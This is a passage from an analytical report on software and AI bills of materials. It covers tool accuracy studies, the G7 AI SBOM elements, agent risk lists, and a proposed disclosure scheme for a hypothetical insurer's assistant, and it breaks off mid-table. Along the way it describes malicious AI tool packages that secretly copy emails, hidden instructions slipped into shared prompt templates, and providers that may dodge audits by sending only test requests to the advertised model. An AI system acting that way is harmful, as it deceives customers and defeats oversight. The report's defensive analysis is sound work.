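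The researchers then removed the lockfiles and left only the manifests, the files in which developers declare the packages they want. Syft and Trivy returned empty SBOMs. This is worse than an error message, because an empty SBOM can look like one for a program with no dependencies. If the insurer searched it for LiteLLM, it would find nothing and might conclude that it was safe.

In the third study, *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) examined the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically. They compared GitHub's lists for 10,000 popular repositories, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages, with lists from Syft, Trivy and Microsoft's SBOM tool. None of GitHub's lists fully met the 2021 US minimum elements, because all of them lacked supplier names. How often they included versions and licences varied by language. The lists also left out indirect dependencies when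 the package that needed them had no recorded version.

All three studies used public source code, while companies sell finished products. In ENISA's survey, 39% of organisations said they generate SBOMs during the software build, when more information about the installed packages may be available. Their SBOMs could be more accurate than those in the studies.

### Why the tools disagree

Some differences are errors, but Prado and colleagues found that most came from systematic choices. Tools name the same package in different ways, look for dependencies in different places, and have different rules about which packages to list.

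For example, suppose the insurer's developers declare two packages for a simplified version of the claims assistant, LiteLLM (version 1.80 or newer) and a program for testing the code. LiteLLM needs 40 more packages and the testing program needs another 20, so a full installation contains 62.

| How the tool makes its list | Packages listed | Entry for LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the lockfile and includes everything | 62 | Exact version |
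| Reads the lockfile but leaves out testing packages | 41 | Exact version |
| Reads only the declared packages | 2 | "1.80 or newer" |
| Needs a lockfile but finds none | 0 | None |

The list of 62 packages is useful for protecting the developers' computers, while the list of 41 better describes what runs in the product. Neither list is wrong, but only two-thirds of the packages appear in both. Prado and colleagues used a reference that included packages needed only for development, so a tool that deliberately omits these would score lower. However, they also calculated separate scores for the packages a product needs when it runs.

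The two-item list could satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act's minimum, since it contains the top-level dependencies. But it would not show whether the insurer had installed a malicious version of LiteLLM, because "1.80 or newer" includes both safe and malicious versions.

cdxgen can solve this problem for JavaScript by installing the packages and recording what it gets. However, a new installation may select newer versions than the product uses. An accurate list therefore has to come from the same installation that the company ships or runs.

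Wang and colleagues trace many of the problems to the SBOM standards, which do not define clearly enough what a list should cover or how to check it. For the tools to agree, someone has to decide questions that better programming cannot settle, such as whether testing packages belong in an SBOM.

### Lists that nobody uses

A company can also produce an accurate SBOM and not use it. In ENISA's survey, 74% of respondents had at least partly automated producing SBOMs for each release, but only 51% had done the same for using them to handle vulnerabilities. 44% called the gap between generating SBOMs and using them moderate, 23% called it significant, and only 7% had closed it. ENISA concludes that organisations use SBOMs mainly for compliance and don't make full use of them for security.

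Earlier research found the same imbalance. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies. In one of them, only 31 of 138 practitioners used SBOMs they had received, and 20 of those 31 did so every week.

The Cyber Resilience Act's SBOM duty has not started, so it is too early to judge its final effect. So far, the prospect of a mandate has increased the number of SBOMs faster than their accuracy or use. The same could easily happen with AI components, which are harder to list than software packages.

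Packages have names and version numbers in public registries, and researchers can check an SBOM against a lockfile. A system prompt usually has neither a public identifier nor a lockfile. One company might list the prompt its product team wrote, while another might list everything the orchestration layer adds before calling the model. Those two texts differed in Grok's July 2025 failure. Companies could also list a document collection as one component or as thousands. If a law required AI component lists without settling these questions, companies could comply with lists that nobody could compare.

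AI component lists would also have to serve a different purpose from SBOMs. A company can search an SBOM for a package with a known vulnerability, but no public database records that version 14 of an insurer's prompt leaves out exclusions. The version number would mainly help someone check whether a test result still applied to the live product. If nobody had tested the product, the number would be of little use outside the company.

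### How much an incomplete list can help

Defenders of SBOMs can fairly reply that an incomplete list is better than none. Suppose 50 of the insurer's programs contain a package with a newly discovered flaw, and its SBOMs include 44% of all packages, as Syft's did for JavaScript. If the flawed package is as likely to be listed as any other, a search will find it in about 22 programs:

50 × 0.44 = 22

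The insurer can start fixing those 22 within minutes while its engineers inspect the other 28. It might wrongly assume those 28 are safe because the package is missing from their lists, but an incomplete SBOM can only confirm that a program contains a component, not rule it out.

The study of GitHub's lists gives this argument some support. Although none of the lists met the US minimum elements, Bhuiyan and colleagues could match them to more known vulnerabilities than the other tools' lists in nearly all the languages. GitHub's lists tended to include more components and more of the identifiers that vulnerability databases use. A missing supplier name does not prevent a match. A missing version is more serious because the search may then report flaws that the installed version does not have, so more matches are not always better.

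People who work with SBOMs also tend to think they help. In one study that O'Donoghue and colleagues reviewed, 17 experts rated the usefulness of SBOMs against supply-chain attacks at 4.2 out of 5 on average. But these are opinions, and none of this research measured whether companies with SBOMs fixed flaws sooner.

The results for cdxgen suggest that companies can avoid very incomplete lists, at least for JavaScript and Rust. A buyer could ask which tool made an SBOM, whether the tool had a lockfile, and whether the list came from the version on sale. The answers could help the buyer judge whether a package missing from the list is also absent from the software.

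## The G7 component list for AI and proposals that go further

For AI components, CISA refers companies to *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, a separate list that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published on 12 May 2026. Germany and Italy led the work, and the cybersecurity agencies of the other five G7 countries and the European Commission took part. The list develops an outline that the group published in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

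The list is voluntary. France's cybersecurity agency presents it as guidance on what companies can reasonably expect from an SBOM for AI, and expects the list to change as the technology develops (ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The list supplements an ordinary SBOM, where the home insurer would still list packages such as LiteLLM.

### Fifty fields in seven clusters

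| Cluster | Fields | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System | 9 | The whole product, including its components, data flow and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, training, licence and limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's origin, content, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the product |
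| Security | 4 | Security controls, certifications, policies and known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operational measures such as uptime |

Most of the metadata fields also appear in ordinary SBOMs. One field records how components are related, including whether one is largely derived from another. An entry for postmark-mcp could therefore have shown that it was a copy of Postmark's server, if the person writing the list had known this.

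The system cluster covers the product as a whole. Besides the name, producer, version and date, it has fields for the components, how data moves between them, what happens to users' data, the kinds of input and output the system handles, and where companies are meant to use it.

The model cluster is the most detailed. It includes a hash of the model's weights, which would show whether anyone had altered them. A company that uses a model on its maker's servers can't calculate this hash and should mark it as unknown. The dataset fields are also hard to fill in, because an insurer that licenses a GPT or Claude model knows little about its training data.

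The last cluster includes security metrics, where a supplier can report test results for either the models or the whole system. The G7 group gives resistance to manipulation as an example. A supplier could report a system-level test there or copy a figure from the model maker's card. The supplier could also leave out a result like the 9.2% rate of unsafe answers that An and colleagues measured with retrieval, because those answers did not involve an attack.

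In total, 23 of the 50 fields describe models and their datasets. Without the ten metadata fields, that is 23 of 40, or 57.5%.

### Where the other components appear

The G7 group did include components beyond the model, but only as examples within four broad fields:

| Component | G7 field | What else the field covers |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | System components | Models and other software |
| Web search, outside services and the protocols agents use to communicate | System data flow | All other movement of data |
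| Tools | Infrastructure software | Firmware, package managers, libraries and frameworks |
| Filters | Security controls | Encryption, access controls, staff procedures and more |

Each model gets 13 fields, but a supplier could cover all its filters in one phrase and would not have to give any filter's version, error rates or position in the product. But a trained filter is also a model, so a careful supplier could list it as one and fill in all 13 fields.

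The insurer's policy documents could be listed as a database or as a dataset. A database might appear only as a name under system components, while a dataset would be listed with a hash, an origin and a sensitivity rating. The G7 group's examples of datasets concern training and evaluation, so many suppliers would probably list documents like these as a database. Two companies with the same kind of retrieval could then publish very different lists.

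The data flow field is the most useful of the four for products that depend on remote services. The G7 group suggests that suppliers describe where data comes from and where it goes, including the interfaces of outside services. The insurer could record that its email tool passes customers' messages to another company, even if the installed package only connects to that company's servers. However, the entry would show the intended destination and would not reveal a secret copy sent to giftshop.club.

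None of the 50 fields in the G7 list is specifically for system prompts, routers, retrieval settings or tool permissions. The G7 text mentions prompts only in connection with prompt injection. A supplier could describe a router under system components, or permissions under access controls, but could also leave these details out and still fill in every field.

Changes to these parts could also go unrecorded. The system's timestamp should show its latest update, but the G7 group's examples are updates to models and other software, so a supplier might not count an edit to a prompt as an update.

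### The autonomy field that the group left out

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered a field recording how far a system makes its own decisions, and recognised that this could help in assessing the damage from a compromise. For example, an attacker could do more harm by taking over an assistant that pays claims than one that only drafts payments for staff to approve.

The group still decided against a separate field for autonomy, though it said the subject might become more relevant as agents develop. It explained that jurisdictions may address autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. That is an understandable reason in a cybersecurity document that seven countries had to agree on, but a supplier doesn't need a legal definition of autonomy to state whether an employee must approve a payment.

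### A list of what an agent may do

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a list that centres on an agent's authority: what it can access, remember, change and delegate. It links to existing SBOMs and AIBOMs for information about packages and training data, and adds these fields:

| Subject | Information in AgentRiskBOM |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Hash and the process for approving changes |
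| Tools | Source, permissions, side effects and level of risk |
| Retrieval and memory | Document sources, sensitivity, storage period and whether the agent logs retrievals |
| Autonomy | Level, actions that need approval and emergency stop |
| Other agents | What the agent can delegate and which memory it shares |
| Logs | Which events the agent records |

Dutta and Moharir's proposal fills most of the gaps in the G7 list, including autonomy. A company can identify its prompt with a hash instead of publishing it, and can mark fields as unknown or not applicable. Dutta and Moharir do not mention routers among their main groups of fields.

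They filled in the list for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. Some write code, some answer questions from documents, and some coordinate several agents. All 13 fitted the format, which suggests it is flexible enough for different kinds of agent. But these agents are publicly documented, and a company's own deployment might be harder to describe.

The researchers then used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as an agent sending an email without approval. For each category, they checked whether each list had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. AgentRiskBOM covered 100% of the relevant risk categories, compared with 20.9% for an AIBOM and 10.5% for an SBOM. But the researchers chose both the scenarios and the fields in their own list, so a high score was almost guaranteed.

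A comparison of 16 topics has the same weakness. AgentRiskBOM scored 14 points, an AIBOM 1.5 and an SBOM 1. On 13 topics, such as prompts, permissions and approvals, Dutta and Moharir gave their own list full marks and the other two zero. On the remaining three (software packages, models and datasets), AgentRiskBOM scored only 1 out of 3, so a company would need the older lists as well. The comparison did not include the G7 list.

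They also made 33 changes to the entries, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging. Their software found every change and identified its type. The test was easy because the researchers made each change in the same file that the software compared. In a real product, a person or program would first have to record the change. If xAI had updated such a file by hand, for example, the file would not have included the old instructions behind Grok's July 2025 failure.

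Finally, the proposal turns each entry into a risk score from 0 to 100. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71. A second formula produced a similar ranking (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical order), but the two formulas gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "elevated", to only 6 of the 13 agents. The scores may help a security team decide which agent to examine first, but the labels are too inconsistent for a buyer to rely on.

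Dutta and Moharir found that most of the agents would leave investigators with little evidence after an incident. On a 100-point scale for the quality of logs and related records, coding agents averaged 34.6 and retrieval agents 21.0. They did not attack any live agents or measure whether AgentRiskBOM helped reviewers find more problems. They describe it as an aid to review, not a safety certificate.

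### Prompt fingerprints and certificates for hosted models

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sketches a simpler Agent Bill of Materials. It requires a hash of the system prompt and a note of whether the prompt came from the developer, the operator or a shared template. The origin matters because companies reuse one another's templates, and an attacker who altered a popular one could add hidden instructions to many products.

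The hash covers the prompt at the moment the software loads it. If the orchestration layer adds text afterwards, the hash will not change. Hashing the model's complete input would catch the addition, but that hash would also change with every customer's message. A company would therefore have to separate the instructions that should stay the same from the text that is supposed to vary.

Chu also suggests a way to identify models that run on their makers' servers. The maker would issue a certificate that links a model's name to a particular version of the service, much as a website's certificate links its address to an encryption key. The insurer could then record which version it used without access to the weights, but would still have to trust the maker not to change the model behind the certificate.

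Nobody has shown that this list works in practice. Chu calls the list a conceptual specification. Chu provides a reference format, a program that checks entries against that format, and 12 software tests, but reports no trial on a real agent.

Chu's claim that attacks like postmark-mcp are "structurally undetectable" without such a list is too strong, because Koi detected that attack without one. The proposed list would have recorded a new hash for version 1.0.16, but harmless updates also change the hash. The tool's declared permission to send email would still have been accurate. The list could have helped operators find the package once they knew it was malicious.

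### Skills that depend on other skills

An agent's skills can have components of their own. Bhardwaj's SkillFortify program generates a list of an agent's skills with each one's permissions, dependencies, known vulnerabilities and trust score. The test on 540 skills measured how well the program detects malicious skills, not whether the list is complete or useful.

The trust score shows the danger of mixing facts with judgements in a component list. It combines the author's identity (30%), an analysis of the skill's behaviour (30%), its popularity and reviews (20%) and its security history (20%). Suppose a skill with no dependencies gets full marks for everything except behaviour, where it scores only 0.2 out of 1:

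0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76

Bhardwaj's scale gives its best label, "formally verified", to any skill that scores at least 0.75, so this skill would get it despite a poor result in the analysis. A buyer would learn more from the four separate scores.

In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the dependencies of agent skills. A skill is usually a text file with instructions for the agent, sometimes accompanied by code. The instructions may tell the agent to install a package, contact an outside service or use another skill. Ordinary SBOM tools miss many of these dependencies because they search package files rather than written instructions.

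The researchers built a tool that reads skills, follows their dependencies and writes the results in an extended SBOM format called SkillBOM. The tool had an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1 on human-labelled examples. They then ran it on 1.43 million public skills and found that about 22% depended on outside services, 15% on software packages and 9% on other skills. A list of packages alone would therefore have missed the most common kind of dependency.

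Many dependencies were also indirect. Among packages from npm and PyPI, more than 70% came from a reused skill and did not appear in the skill the user had chosen. For MCP servers with possible vulnerabilities, the share was 93%. If the insurer installed a skill for reading repair invoices, that skill might use a second one that sends the invoices to an outside server, and an employee who read only the first skill would not find out.

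Names are a poor way to identify skills, since 59% of skills shared a name with at least one other. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend recording the source repository and an exact version. These counts cover published skills, including copies, and do not measure how often anyone uses them. Using this method, the researchers also found copies of a known malicious skill in a public repository and reported them to its developers.

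A list of installed skills does not show which ones an agent used for a particular task. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a separate record for each run, listing the available skills, the ones the agent activated and their versions. If a customer disputed a claim, the insurer could check whether the agent had used the invoice skill to process it. Such a record is closer to a log than to an SBOM, and it would be too detailed to send to every buyer.

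### What CycloneDX and SPDX can express

SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main SBOM formats, both cover AI to some extent. According to *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026), SPDX 3.0 has standard entries for AI models and datasets, while the machine-learning version of CycloneDX covers model cards, training parameters, ethical considerations and the origin of data.

CycloneDX can also describe cloud software. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) lists data flows, interface types and the locations of remote services among the fields of such a description. The insurer could use these fields to describe a remote MCP server.

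The formats have fewer standard fields for agent-specific components. According to Chu, CycloneDX has equivalents for the names and versions of models and tools, but not for a system prompt's hash or origin, or for a tool's permissions. Bhardwaj nevertheless includes permissions in CycloneDX-compatible files. Such files can contain extra information, but another company's software may not be able to interpret it. Agreeing on names and meanings for these fields is therefore a bigger task than finding somewhere to store them.

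The available generators also concentrate on models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes one from OWASP, a software security organisation. The generator takes the name of a model on the sharing site Hugging Face, collects the published information about it and writes a CycloneDX file with the model as the component. This could save the insurer some work if it used an open model, but the file would contain nothing about the insurer's own prompt, documents or tools.

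Pepe and colleagues tested their SPDX generator on eight machine-learning projects, including one that analysed X-rays for signs of COVID. They rated 59% of the 124 generated fields as error-free and another 32% as good with minor omissions. The tool did best with information it could copy from structured records. It did worse, and sometimes invented details, when a language model had to summarise code and documentation. Describing an assembled product could be harder, since several companies may hold the information.

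### Whether suppliers or buyers will drive adoption

In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that suppliers need a clearer list before AIBOMs can become common. Friedman led much of the US government's work on SBOMs, and both now work with the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They point out that minimum elements are supposed to be a baseline, while the G7 group states that its elements are not mandatory. They also consider some fields, such as security controls, too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They count 48 fields in the G7 list, although the published text has 50.

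Without an agreed baseline, some suppliers may do too little, and others may spend money collecting information that nobody uses. Friedman and Leiserson want software companies, security experts and buyers to agree on a smaller set through an open process, as those groups did for SBOMs. Their starting point would list the orchestration software and the layers that connect tools in an ordinary SBOM. It would also include datasets used for retrieval, which would settle where the insurer's policy documents belong.

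Buyers could create demand by asking for AIBOMs in contracts, and governments could do so through purchasing rules or laws. Friedman and Leiserson want work on both sides to proceed together. They know of at least two major contractors that claim to prepare AIBOMs internally already, possibly because they expect governments to require them. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has included AIBOMs in its technical guidelines since July 2025. In the EU, the G7 list could help companies meet some of their AI Act duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

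The history of SBOMs suggests that buyers will not create enough demand through contracts alone. In ENISA's survey, few organisations required SBOMs in their supplier contracts, while the EU's upcoming legal requirement had already increased spending on SBOM tools. A large government buyer might have more influence than a private company, but would need to specify which fields it wanted. If the insurer's contract required only "an AIBOM", the insurer could receive a complete description of the base model and nothing about the rest of the product.

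People who build AIBOM tools welcomed the G7 list but disagreed about how close it is to a usable standard. CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’* quotes Dmitry Raidman, a co-founder of the security company Cybeats, who thought the list covered 80% to 90% of what companies need and provided a clear baseline. His main criticism was that it deals poorly with what happens while a system is running. Daniel Bardenstein, the head of Manifest Cyber, worried that organisations might struggle to put it into practice. Friedman told CyberScoop that the list contained useful types of data but added, "These aren't the minimum elements." Raidman and Bardenstein have both built AIBOM generators, so they may benefit if more companies need one.

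Other analysts were more concerned about accuracy. In CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research pointed out that an AIBOM records what a supplier says is in a product but doesn't prove that the list is complete or that the controls work. For riskier uses, Gogia recommended that buyers also ask for evidence such as attack test results and descriptions of data flows. A buyer would then have to check that this evidence and the AIBOM both describe the version running in production.

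## What a component disclosure should contain, tested against the cases

The G7 list and the researchers' proposals each cover some of an AI product's components. To help in the cases discussed so far, a disclosure would also have to account for components that change after publication and components that are acceptable on their own but cause harm together.

### What went wrong in nine cases

In this table, an unlisted part is one that the people affected might not have found in public documents or an ordinary package list.

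| Case | Unlisted part | Changed part | Acceptable parts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with Wikipedia retrieval | No | No | Yes |
| Grok, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlienChat | Yes | No | No |
| ChatGPT's model switching | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | No | Yes | Yes |
| postmark-mcp | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Sometimes | Yes | No |
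| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Sometimes | Yes | No |

A change caused or contributed to the problem in seven of the nine cases. That share probably exaggerates the importance of changes, because users notice a product that suddenly gets worse more easily than one that has always been weak. For example, only an experiment revealed that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers when it used retrieval.

Unlisted parts included AlienChat's prompts and the old instructions behind Grok's July failure. Whether postmark-mcp and LiteLLM were listed depended on how the operator had installed each package.

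Combinations are the hardest to disclose, since every entry can look harmless, as Grok's instruction to match the tone of a post did.

### Fields for eight kinds of component

The disclosure proposed in the next table covers all three problems. E marks a field that already appears in the lists from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group or CISA, at least as an example under a broader heading. P marks a field that researchers have proposed, mainly Dutta and Moharir and Chu. N marks a new field.

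| Component | Identity and supplier | Version | Settings that change behaviour | Permissions | System-level test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and maker (E) | Version and date (E) | Reasoning effort (N) | What the host may do with users' data (E) | Harmful and ordinary requests with all other parts running |
| Instructions | Author of each part (P) | Hash and date (P) | Text the software adds before each call (N) | Who edits and who approves (P) | Tasks where a missing or extra instruction would matter |
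| Retrieval | Documents and their owner (E) | Date or hash of the collection (E) | Search method and number of passages (N) | Who can retrieve which documents (E) | The same requests with retrieval on and off |
| Tools | Publisher and source (E) | Version and hash (E) | Whether the tool updates itself (N) | What it reads, writes and sends (P) | Tasks that record every action and outgoing message |
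| Filters | Name and supplier (E) | Version of the classifier or rules (N) | Threshold and position (N) | What it can block or change (N) | Harmful and harmless requests with filters on and off |
| Router | Models it can choose (N) | Date of the routing rules (N) | Reasons for switching (N) | Whether it can override the user's choice (N) | The same requests through every route |
| Memory | What it stores and where (P) | Version of the storage rules (N) | Storage period (P) | Which users and agents share it (P) | Long sessions, and similar questions from different users |
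| Orchestration | Frameworks and packages (E) | Build and hash (E) | Step limit and logging (P) | Keys and network access (P) | Complete tasks from start to finish |

Of the 32 marked fields, 11 already exist, 9 come from proposals and 12 are new. Several of the new fields address particular cases. The field for text the software adds would cover the old instructions in Grok's July failure. The field for automatic updates would cover the server that downloaded LiteLLM six minutes after the malicious upload.

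A remote tool may have no version number. An operator could instead give the date of the tool's last audit, as Chu's sample entry for an MCP server does.

The test column has no letters because none of the existing lists links each test result to the versions that produced it, though some may leave room for results. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, does something similar with a separate record of the evidence for each claim about a system, how independent that evidence is and when it expires.

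An operator cannot replace these tests with separate tests of each part. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the same orchestration software raised one model to the top score on one measure and left another model's score unchanged. If the insurer replaces its model, its earlier tests of the orchestration layer may no longer apply.

System-level tests are also less common. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. The test column would therefore take the most work to complete.

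### The insurer's assistant, filled in

The home insurer's disclosure on 1 December 2026 might contain these invented entries:

| Component | Identity and supplier | Version | Settings | Permissions | System-level test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Large model A and small model B, from one maker | A 4.2 and B 4.0 | Medium reasoning effort | Maker stores messages for 30 days and may not train on them | 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests |
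| Instructions | Insurer's product team | Prompt 52, with hash | Software adds the date and policy number | Two employees approve each edit | 200 questions about exclusions |
| Retrieval | Insurer's policies and public guides | Collection of 1 December | Five passages per question | Customers can retrieve only their own policy and public guides | Harmful requests with retrieval on and off; requests for another customer's policy |
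| Tools | Policy lookup and claim opening from one vendor; remote email service from another | Lookup 3.1, claims 3.4, email unknown | Installed tools do not update themselves; the email service can change at any time | Claim tool writes to claims records; email goes only to the customer's registered address | 100 claims, with a record of every entry and email |
| Filters | Input filter from the model's maker; output filter from the insurer | Input 8, output 14 | Threshold withheld from the public | Can block text but not rewrite it | The harmful and harmless requests, with filters on and off |
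| Router | Insurer's own rule | Rule 6 | Questions about cover go to A, others to B | Customers cannot choose a model | The same requests through A and B |
| Memory | Conversations and saved answers, on the insurer's servers | Rule 3 | Conversations last 30 days, saved answers one day | Customers share no saved answers | Similar questions from two customers |
| Orchestration | Insurer's code and LiteLLM | Build 219, with hash | Six steps at most; logging on | Model and database keys; approved addresses only | 50 claims from first message to final record |

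The insurer would publish the results with this configuration. If the product gave harmful answers to 4 of 1,000 harmful requests, the measured rate would be 0.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.1% and 1.0%. The insurer should therefore state the number of requests as well as the percentage.

The email service's version reads "unknown". Operators who cannot see a part can still disclose that information is missing, as CISA asks SBOM authors to do. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers of AI systems to record such "known unknowns" too.

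This unknown part is less dangerous if the insurer's own mail server enforces the limit on recipients. The email service would still receive the messages, so the insurer would also need contract terms on how the supplier stores them.

Contracts could also require notice of changes, although a small operator may not be able to negotiate such a term. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Claude without warning and could appeal only through an online form.

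### When to disclose and when to test

Suppose the insurer's model maker releases four updates a year, the product team edits the prompt every week, suppliers release 12 tool updates a month, and the document collection refreshes every night. The assistant then changes this many times a year:

4 + 52 + 144 + 365 = 565

If a full test took two working days, testing after each of the 565 changes would take 1,130 working days, about a year's work for five employees. Publishing 565 notices would take less work, but readers would struggle to find the few that mattered.

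The insurer should still record every change internally and run a short automatic test after each one. A new disclosure or full test would then depend on what changed:

| Event | New disclosure | New full test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or routing rule | Yes | Yes |
| New supplier, or a new company that receives customers' data | Yes | Yes |
| Broader permissions for a tool, memory or retrieval | Yes | Yes |
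| A weaker filter or fewer approval steps | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt edit, or other change to settings or code | If the short test shows a meaningful difference | If the short test shows a meaningful difference |
| Tool update with the same permissions | If the short test shows a meaningful difference | If the short test shows a meaningful difference |
| Document refresh | If it adds a new kind of document or changes the results | If it adds a new kind of document or changes the results |
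| Discovery of a compromised component | Immediately | After the repair |
| Three months without a full test | With the new results | Yes |

If six prompt edits, eight tool updates and two document refreshes a year met these conditions, the insurer would run 16 full tests for them and four for the model updates. These 20 tests would cover 3.5% of the 565 changes and take 40 days of work.

Unlike the AI Act's definition of a "substantial modification", most of these triggers depend only on facts an operator can check immediately, such as whether a tool can now send email. Prompt edits still need the short test, as Claude Code's word limit showed.

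The short test should compare each version with the last fully tested one. Suppose each week's prompt edit lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and the alarm goes off at a loss of one point. Comparing each version with the previous week's would never trigger the alarm, but comparing it with the last fully tested version would trigger it at the tenth edit.

The three-month limit is a judgement, but some limit is necessary because the conditions in which people use a product can change even when its components do not. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users may adapt to a system or find new uses for it after launch. The insurer's customers might start asking about a kind of storm damage that its test questions never covered.

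### Who should receive which fields

The public, business customers and regulators need different amounts of detail. A business customer might be a bank that offers the insurer's assistant on its own website.

| Column of the disclosure | Public | Business customers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and supplier | Model names, kinds of tools and documents, and companies that receive personal data | Every component and supplier | The same, with the full package list |
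| Version | Dates of the disclosure and last full test | Every version and hash | Full history of changes |
| Settings | Effects that users may notice, such as model switching and storage periods | All settings except filter thresholds | All settings, including thresholds and the text of the instructions |
| Permissions | What the product can do with users' data, money or records | All permissions and approval steps | The same, with records showing how the operator enforces them |
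| System-level test | Main results, number of requests and both filter error rates | Results for each route, with methods | Test questions and logs |

These divisions apply to all eight components. Each group would receive everything in the columns to its left, and regulators would receive the more sensitive material on request.

Companies may object that their prompts and documents are trade secrets. Business customers can make do with hashes of these, as Dutta and Moharir propose for prompts, but a hash does not reveal what changed. In Grok's May failure, a hash would have shown that someone had edited the prompt, but not that the new text called for a particular political answer. Regulators therefore need access to the text itself.

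Suppliers keep some information about their components secret. Friedman and Leiserson note that the largest model makers often treat their training data as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the relevant fields and mark the information as missing, in the hope that buyers' questions will gradually make suppliers more open.

Disclosure could also help attackers. If the insurer published its exact LiteLLM version, an attacker who knew of a flaw in that version could find the insurer as easily as a defender could. A published filter threshold could help someone find requests that score just below it. These risks are a good reason to keep those fields off a public page, but not to withhold them from everyone. CISA allows access controls on SBOMs but says the controls should not stop authorised parties from sharing the information or using it in trusted security tools.

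The public fields carry some risk too, because an attacker could learn from them that the assistant sends email and try to exploit that. But anyone could discover this by opening a claim, and customers have a strong interest in knowing it.

### How to check a disclosure

A regulator or customer can check a disclosure in several ways, each of which leaves something unproven.

A digital signature does not show that a list is complete. The signature will still be valid if the insurer forgets to list its email service.

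An inventory taken from the running system is better evidence of what the product uses. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reconstructs a program's starting environment, records which dependencies the program loads while running, and detects changes. The tests used data analysis workloads rather than customer assistants.

The insurer could use the same idea to compare its live prompt, permissions and packages with the disclosed versions. This would not reveal the code on a supplier's servers or whether the product behaves well. An attacker who controlled the insurer's server might also falsify the inventory, so the insurer should run the comparison from a separate system.

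Audits can examine behaviour as well as components. According to Davis and colleagues, independent auditors in aviation test for faults at the system level. AI audits are less consistent. The researchers screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that looked beyond the model to how systems fit together. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one.

Some audits also measured less than they claimed. One that claimed to examine systems for classifying skin cancer measured only the models' performance. Dependence on outside suppliers limited what auditors could examine at the drug company AstraZeneca. Even a good audit covers only the version the auditors tested.

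A customer may also want to know whether a supplier is running the model it sells. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models and found evidence consistent with some of their endpoints not running the model they claimed to run. The result may not apply to official providers, but it shows that a model's name in a disclosure needs checking.

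Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test that needs only the service's written answers and a copy of the claimed model. The tester sends about 200 requests and calculates how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

An honest provider may use a different temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. This tends to shift all the scores together, so the test adjusts for one temperature across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. With short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the test would flag the service if it counted more than seven out of 200.

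Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 ordinary services that they considered honest. No service had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. Auditing one service cost less than $0.16 in API charges.

The test was much worse at detecting some close relatives of the claimed model. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release on its developer's own platform, the test caught at most 7% of cases with longer answers. It also flagged one service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, although that service was open about adding its own system prompt. A flag therefore justifies questioning the supplier but doesn't prove fraud.

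The insurer could not use this method on most GPT, Claude or Gemini models because it has no copy of their weights. Suppliers might also try to evade tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) states that a good audit has to keep working when the provider takes countermeasures, such as recognising test requests and sending only those to the advertised model.

Contracts can make these checks more effective. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a difference between a list and the delivered product could itself be a breach of contract. A customer who found an undisclosed tool would not have to prove that the tool caused harm.

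### The cases under four possible rules

A law could require documentation of the model only, a bare list of components (names, suppliers and versions, as in an ordinary SBOM), system-level tests without a list, or the full disclosure with its triggers and live checks. The next table shows the estimated effect each would have had on the nine cases.

| Case | Model only | Bare list | Tests without a list | Full disclosure |
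|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with retrieval | No difference | No difference | Prevented, if the operator acted on the result | Prevented, if the operator acted on the result |
| Grok, May 2025 | No difference | No difference | No difference | Shortened |
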